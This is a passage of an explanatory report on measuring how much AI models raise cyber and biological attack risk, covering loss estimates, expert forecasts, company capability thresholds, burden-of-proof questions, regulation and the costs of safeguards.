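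Evidence about the AI model has little effect on the total. The 60 per cent success rate for AT3 comes from Mythos Preview completing AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. By this method, a model that never completed the network would still add $49.9 billion. For the separate stages of an AT3 attack, Anterola and colleagues use success rates that Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimated for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. These rates multiply to 8.4 per cent, about a seventh of the 60 per cent figure. Using 8.4 per cent instead would lower the total only to about $52 billion.

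The $1 billion benchmark doesn't fit the calculation. SB 53 refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a year's total from many small ones, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. On their figures, a rise of about 1 per cent in phishing attempts would be enough to exceed $1 billion. Almost any popular chatbot that writes convincing emails might cause that, so the benchmark can't distinguish an unusually dangerous model from an ordinary one.

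Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative, and their proposed rule does not depend on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate on the simulated network is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. They intend this to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the requirement, but with the type of interval they specify, one success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero and so triggers it.

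In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. The rapid-progress figure is about 52 per cent higher than the slow-progress one, while Anterola and colleagues' added loss is 14 per cent of their baseline. This comparison is rough because the forecast covers several years of progress and only losses that victims report, so the two percentages could both be right.

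### Estimates for biological attacks

Cybercrime is common enough to count, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can measure how often people attempt them or succeed. Anterola and colleagues therefore give no figure for biology, while other researchers rely on expert judgement.

Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) estimates the risk that would follow from a measurable amount of uplift. Suppose AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of attack planning also finds a significant effect. In the published summary, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. A PDF version of the report gives a rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, or 12,000 additional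 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the assumed average were a tenth as large, the same uplift would produce a tenth of the expected deaths. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, but with high uncertainty.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a larger survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, it was 1.25 per cent. It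 then fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, so on this view the risk a capable model adds depends mostly on the safeguards around it.

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now 1.5 per cent. Yet the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year, before the results of the Active Site laboratory trial, again gave a median of 0.3 per cent. The two panels may have differed, or forecasters may have stopped treating a high test score as a sign of danger after a model achieved one and no epidemic followed.

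Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a repeat laboratory trial would change the estimate. If 5 per cent of novices succeeded without AI and 25 per cent with it, a fivefold uplift, the median chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3 per cent.

A calculation reproduces these answers fairly well. Suppose 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3 per cent come from people like the trial's novices and grow in proportion to their success, while the other 0.2 points, which include laboratory accidents, stay fixed. If the novices' success rate rises fivefold, the total becomes 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7 per cent, and if it rises tenfold, the total becomes 1.2 per cent. The forecasters did not describe their reasoning this way, but the calculation shows how someone can accept a large uplift figure and still expect a much smaller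 rise in total risk.

Formal procedures can make such judgements more consistent. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, each expert gives a best guess and an interval for every quantity in the calculation, following a protocol designed to reduce overconfidence. The researchers also ask language models to act as experts, because human experts are scarce and expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about these methods, describes checking the estimates against real outcomes as a key unresolved problem. Human experts disagree with each other, so a language model that reproduces their answers may still be wrong.

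### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies mostly avoid these calculations and rely on the capability thresholds in their policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* collects the wording for chemical and biological weapons as of April 2026, paraphrased here:

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
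| Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly help stronger groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| OpenAI High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
| OpenAI Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole technical process without human intervention |
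| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | Give people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale |

CB-1, High and uplift level 1 describe roughly the same situation, but only Google DeepMind's wording mentions expected harm. A model could therefore help novices enough to reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, if very few people would use that help to attack anyone. A model can also meet OpenAI's Critical threshold with no human participant, so part of that threshold does not involve uplift.

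OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. Google DeepMind's framework calls for an internal review of the safeguards before general release. When Anthropic first applied protections at the CB-1 level, in 2025, it added filters for dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Since its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy has called for a compelling argument that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The rewritten policy does not name in advance the tests that would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

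Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons again in May 2026, so the CB-2 wording above is out of date. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, provides for published risk reports and external reviews of them.

The policies differ more on cyber attacks. Google DeepMind again refers to uplift and expected harm. OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish. It does not require a comparison with people who lack the model. Anthropic said in its earlier policy that cyber attacks might need a threshold, but dropped the category in the February 2026 version.

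### How evidence has led to decisions

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had. The table, based on the record in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, shows how companies judged this and later models on biological risk:

| Model | Evidence the company reported | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Uplift ratio of 1.82 on written protocols | CB-1 as a precaution |
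| GPT-5, August 2025 | No definitive evidence that it met the threshold | High as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Ratio of 1.97, just under a limit of 2 set in advance | CB-1 kept; ruling out CB-2 "less clear" |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors | CB-1 kept; ruling out CB-2 "less clear" |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed | CB-1 kept; CB-2 not crossed |
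| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | "Modest" uplift | High kept |

In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's uplift threshold. By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had largely shifted its focus from how much a model helps beginners to whether it could replace expert researchers.

Human trials informed some of these decisions but settled few of them. Opus 4's ratio did not show that beginners could make a weapon, and Opus 4.5's ratio was below 2 by far less than a small trial's margin of error.

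In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to similar evidence about cyber attacks. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and opened a separate access programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on the same network, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues treat this as a failure of policy. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from general release, so the lack of a threshold did not prevent a cautious decision. But it made the decision harder to predict, and Anthropic's policy would also have allowed general release.

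Some later decisions had no direct link to an uplift figure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had already released. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

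### The burden of proof

A company that says it "cannot rule out" that its model has crossed a threshold has too little evidence that the model is safe, not proof that it is dangerous. If companies had to prove danger before adding safeguards, the same evidence could lead them to leave the safeguards out.

The less informative a trial is, the more the decision about safeguards depends on the burden of proof. For example, a company might promise safeguards for any model that at least doubles novices' success. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues neither demonstrated nor ruled out a doubling. After such a result, the company would add safeguards if its policy required it to rule out a doubling, but not if the policy required proof of one.

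Placing the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe makes sense when safeguards cost much less than the harm they might prevent. Suppose safeguards would cost $20 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $1 billion of expected harm. The safeguards are then worth adding if the model has more than a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. A 2 per cent chance is far from proof of danger, so a rule that required such proof before adding safeguards would leave out many worth having.

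One criticism of "cannot rule out" is that it is too broad. If a developer promises protection whenever a model might "significantly help", the promise may eventually cover every competent model. Anthropic made a similar point about its own policy in April 2026. It said that, on a very literal reading of CB-2, Opus 4.7 and many existing models already provided significant help, but that this reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so the next month.

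Other critics think companies can get out of their commitments too easily. When a company rewrites a threshold that its models have arguably crossed, it may be correcting a bad definition or avoiding an inconvenient one, and outsiders have little way to tell which. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared 12 companies' policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition nobody can say how much evidence is needed to rule out a danger.

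Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, objects that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the dispute in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied by listing precautions that Anthropic had taken to its own disadvantage, including delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering biology requests, which presumably also affects legitimate users. But Calvin's objection is about what Anthropic has promised to do when such choices get harder, and the precautions it has already chosen to take don't resolve that.

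### Laws and official guidance

Neither California nor the European Union requires a particular uplift ratio or a standard comparison group. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking them. A company that skips an uplift trial therefore breaks its framework only if the framework promised one.

SB 53 contains a limited comparison with existing tools. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles an AI-free baseline, but it compares the information available rather than what a person can do with it. A model might use only public facts to coach a beginner through a task they could not have completed with a search engine. That would be uplift, but the developer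 could argue that the exclusion covers it.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to give their frameworks to the AI Office. The code lists human uplift studies as an example of an evaluation method, and its description of CBRN risk refers to lowering barriers for malicious actors. Testing whether a model lowers a barrier requires a comparison group, but the code does not specify which tools that group should have.

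The misuse guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology comes closest to requiring the comparison, because it takes the marginal-risk approach that CSIS recommends, but developers follow it voluntarily.

### Review above a set ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to go further and require a review whenever a model's uplift ratio exceeds a preset threshold or the model can do something qualitatively new. They do not say what the threshold should be.

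A regulator could apply a fixed ratio without estimating how many people will attempt an attack or how many would die, which nobody can do reliably for biological weapons. A fixed ratio would also prevent a company from deciding what "significant" means after seeing its results.

But the same ratio can mean very different amounts of harm. Suppose one kind of attack causes 1 expected death a year and another causes 1,000. A model with a ratio of 5 on the rarer kind adds 4 expected deaths a year, while a model with a ratio of 1.2 on the common kind adds 200. A rule that requires review at a ratio of 2 would catch only the less harmful model. Regulators could set a lower ratio for common harms such as fraud, but they would then need at least a rough estimate of the existing harm.

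Small trials also make any exact limit unreliable. Suppose the limit on the uplift ratio is 2, each group has nine people, and the standard deviation of each group's scores is 40 per cent of its average. A model with a true ratio of 2.3 would measure below 2 nearly a quarter of the time, and one with a true ratio of 1.7 would measure above 2 about a fifth of the time. A company could also repeat a trial until it got a result below the limit, unless the rule required it to report every trial.

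These errors matter less if exceeding the limit triggers a review rather than a ban, since a harmless model that exceeds it by chance would face only further scrutiny. A regulator could therefore set the limit low and apply it to the upper end of the confidence interval. Companies would then have a reason to run larger trials, because a narrower interval would make it easier to stay below the limit.

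### The benefits of the same uplift

A biological attacker needs largely the same skills as a student or vaccine researcher, so a trial built on harmless proxy tasks measures a benefit as directly as a danger. If a new model had doubled the number of novices who could grow cells and assemble DNA in the Active Site trial, biology teachers would have had good reason to welcome the result.

Models that find weaknesses in software also help cyber defenders, who can fix those weaknesses first. In their $67.9 billion estimate, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no help. They calculate that if better defences prevented three-quarters of the added loss from AT1 and AT2 attackers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Preventing all of that loss would still leave about $18 billion, mostly from ransomware and data theft at large companies. The two lower totals are only examples,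 because the researchers did not measure how much AI helps defenders.

Safeguards reduce a model's benefits as well as its danger. Suppose 100,000 students and researchers and 10 would-be attackers ask a model about dangerous biology each year. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the attackers and blocks 2 per cent of everyone else would stop 9 attackers and block 2,000 legitimate users. If each attacker had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, the filter would save 90 lives a year on average. Whether that justifies blocking the 2,000 users depends on what they would have done with the answers, and some of them might have been working on vaccines. Giving vetted researchers separate access would recover much of the lost benefit, but a trained attacker with a respectable job might also pass the vetting.
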